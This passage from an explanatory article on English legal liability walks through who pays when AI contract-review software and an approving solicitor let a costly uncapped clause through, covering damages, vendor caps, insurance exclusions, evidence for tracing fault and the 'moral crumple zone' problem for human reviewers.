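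The supplier must also prove what would have happened if the solicitor had done the job properly. English courts handle this as the loss of a chance when it depends on how someone else would have reacted. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company sued solicitors who had not warned it about a risk in a deal, and the court held that the company needed to show a real chance that the other side would have agreed to better terms. Suppose the supplier would have proposed a separate cap of £5m for data breaches, that there was a 60% chance of the customer agreeing, and that the supplier would have signed anyway if the customer had refused. The better term would have saved it £15m, so the damages are

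> 0.6 × (£20m − £5m) = £9m

The supplier may get less than that. Law firms often limit their liability in the letter that sets out their terms, and this firm's limit might be £5m. The court could also reduce the damages for contributory negligence if the supplier was partly to blame, for example by ignoring a warning about the software. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the UKJT added this defence to its final version.

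### Vendors and insurers

The supplier lost £20m because there was no clause limiting its liability. The firm could try to pass some of the loss to the software vendor, but a vendor's standard terms usually do limit what it has to pay, often to a year's fees. Under that limit, a firm that paid £30,000 a year would recover at most £30,000. An English court can strike out an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, but it is less likely to do so for a business that could have negotiated or bought elsewhere.

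Some customers now negotiate harder with vendors. PYMNTS's *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (2026) describes an article by the lawyer Reece Clark, who argues that separate AI terms in vendor contracts have become companies' main protection. These terms can cover what the vendor's system does or fails to do, breaches of the law, and who pays for a serious mistake. A large bank may get them, but a small supplier often has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

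Without a contract, a claim against the developer is harder still. The UKJT thought that the developer of a narrowly targeted application was likely to be liable for careless work, but that the developer of a general-purpose model usually would not be liable for uses it could not foresee. A vendor of contract-review software is much closer to the first kind of developer. However, English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the defendant took responsibility for them, and most vendors' terms require a lawyer to check the output.

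Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, won't help the supplier either. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, which probably don't include pure software, although the Law Commission plans to review the Act. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive. Bauer explains that this directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. It compensates only individuals, so a company with a bad contract can't use it.

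Insurance could cover much of the firm's share. Bauer also refers to exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. The best known are optional clauses for American general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so a client would not look to them after bad legal advice. An exclusion in a law firm's professional policy would matter much more. English solicitors' firms must have a minimum amount of cover, usually £3m, on terms set by their regulator that allow only certain exclusions. Firms negotiate the terms of any cover above that amount. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an article on medical claims, advises insurers to consider how their policies deal with AI.

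Who pays can depend on the exact wording of an exclusion. If a policy excludes any claim "arising from the use of AI", the insurer may refuse to pay a claim over clause 19, even though the solicitor's failure to read it was an ordinary human mistake. If the policy excludes only errors in AI output that nobody reviewed, the firm has a better argument for cover.

This table compares a law firm using the software with the supplier running the agent itself. It uses the invented figures above and assumes that the vendor broke its contract.

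| Who pays | Law firm approved the reply | Supplier ran the agent itself |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | £15m | £19.97m |
| Law firm's compulsory insurance | £3m | None |
| Law firm's extra insurance, or the firm if that policy excludes AI | £1.97m | None |
| Vendor | £30,000 | £30,000 |

Most of the loss stays with the supplier in both cases. If its in-house lawyer had approved the reply, the result would be close to the second column, because companies rarely sue their employees for mistakes and few employees could pay. If the supplier can't pay the customer £20m, the customer will bear part of the loss too, even though it won the argument over clause 19.

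### Finding out whose fault it was

Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) describes a report in which an American Bar Association task force asked whether the developer, the data provider or the lawyer who approved the work is at fault when AI makes a mistake. The task force expects courts to settle this case by case. Courts will need evidence of how each mistake happened.

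An error in a template is fairly simple to trace. If the supplier's template had printed the wrong cap, anyone could enter the same answers in the same version and get the same wrong figure. The version history would show who changed the formula and when. Officials used this kind of evidence to find the affected forms in the Form E case.

Clause 19 may have been accepted because the playbook had a gap, a rule was lost in conversion or the model didn't follow the right rule. The software may also have flagged the clause, only for the solicitor to approve it anyway. Each explanation suggests that a different person is responsible, and more than one may be true.

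| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every draft as each side sent and received it, with attachments | Whether the software and the solicitor had clause 19 in front of them |
| The playbook in force that day, and who approved it | Whether anyone had written a rule for this case |
| The instructions the software made from the playbook | Whether the conversion lost or changed the rule |
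| The model's version and settings, and the full prompt, including any past contracts the software retrieved | Whether the model had the information it needed |
| The rules the software applied to each clause, and its output | Where the mistake first appeared |
| What the solicitor saw, opened and changed, and when | Whether the solicitor had a real chance to catch it |
| The permissions to send and sign | Who authorised the reply |

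The UKJT suggests that experts could investigate by running the prompts again and trying different scenarios. They should repeat each test many times because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. If the model accepts clause 19 in 40 of 100 runs, fairly modest testing would have exposed the problem, which counts against anyone who put the software into use without that testing. If the expert then adds a rule about uncapped promises to the playbook and the model never accepts the clause again, the gap in the playbook was probably an important cause. If the model accepts the clause only once in 100 runs, it is harder to blame anyone for failing to foresee the mistake, and the solicitor's review becomes more important.

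This method works only if the same model is still available. Vendors often replace their models, and a newer one might reject clause 19 every time, but that would not show how the old one behaved. UNCITRAL's guide mentions operation logs as useful information, but acknowledges that the parties may not have access to them when another company provides the system. When it buys the software, the supplier should therefore ask for a copy of the logs, notice of each update and access to old versions for a reasonable time. The usual time limit for suing on a contract in England is six years, so the supplier should keep its records for that long.

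Sometimes the records won't be enough. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, who wants it to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. The UKJT, however, thinks courts can adapt existing exceptions to the usual rule that a claimant must prove the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's mistake. For example, if several parties each contributed to a loss, it may be enough to prove that one of them contributed materially. Courts developed these exceptions mostly for industrial disease and medical cases, so it is uncertain whether they would extend them to a company that lost money on a contract.

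### The person who takes the blame

A record of who clicked "approve" is easy to keep and understand, but it may not show how much control that person had. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can take the blame when a complex automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

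One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, after automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height. Blaming only pilot error leaves out the people who designed the automation and decided how to train pilots for its failure.

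A solicitor who has to approve 300 replies a day is in a similar position. If the firm sets the number, the vendor designs the report and someone else writes the playbook, the solicitor's name on the approval shows very little about who could have prevented a mistake. The solicitor may face professional discipline for the mistake even if the partner who bought the software to save money on reviews does not.

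The main argument for holding a named solicitor responsible is that clients need somebody to answer to them. The supplier can't be expected to work out whether a prompt or a playbook was at fault before it knows whom to sue. A named solicitor with a licence and insurance has good reason to check the work, and can refuse to use a tool that makes proper checking impossible. The Delaware judges' argument about filings also applies to reviewers. If they could avoid responsibility by blaming the software, they would have less reason to read what they approve.

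Both arguments can be right, because they concern different relationships. The supplier's claim is against the law firm, which has to answer for its solicitors and its choice of software, so the supplier doesn't have to find the employee at fault. Inside the firm, partners can ask who had the time, information and authority to stop the mistake. The solicitor with 300 replies had very little of any of these. The lawyer at Simpson Thacher had three file numbers to check and could have refused to approve the list, so it would be hard to call that lawyer a crumple zone.

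Elish's objection still applies where the penalty is personal. The firm and its insurers pay a client's damages, but only an individual can lose a licence to practise. Firms could reduce the unfairness by naming a partner who is responsible for the reviewers' workload, in addition to a solicitor who is responsible for each reply. They could also let reviewers block a reply without asking permission. That power might have helped in the General Motors case if, as the lenders alleged, the junior lawyer ignored a paralegal who had noticed the wrong filing.
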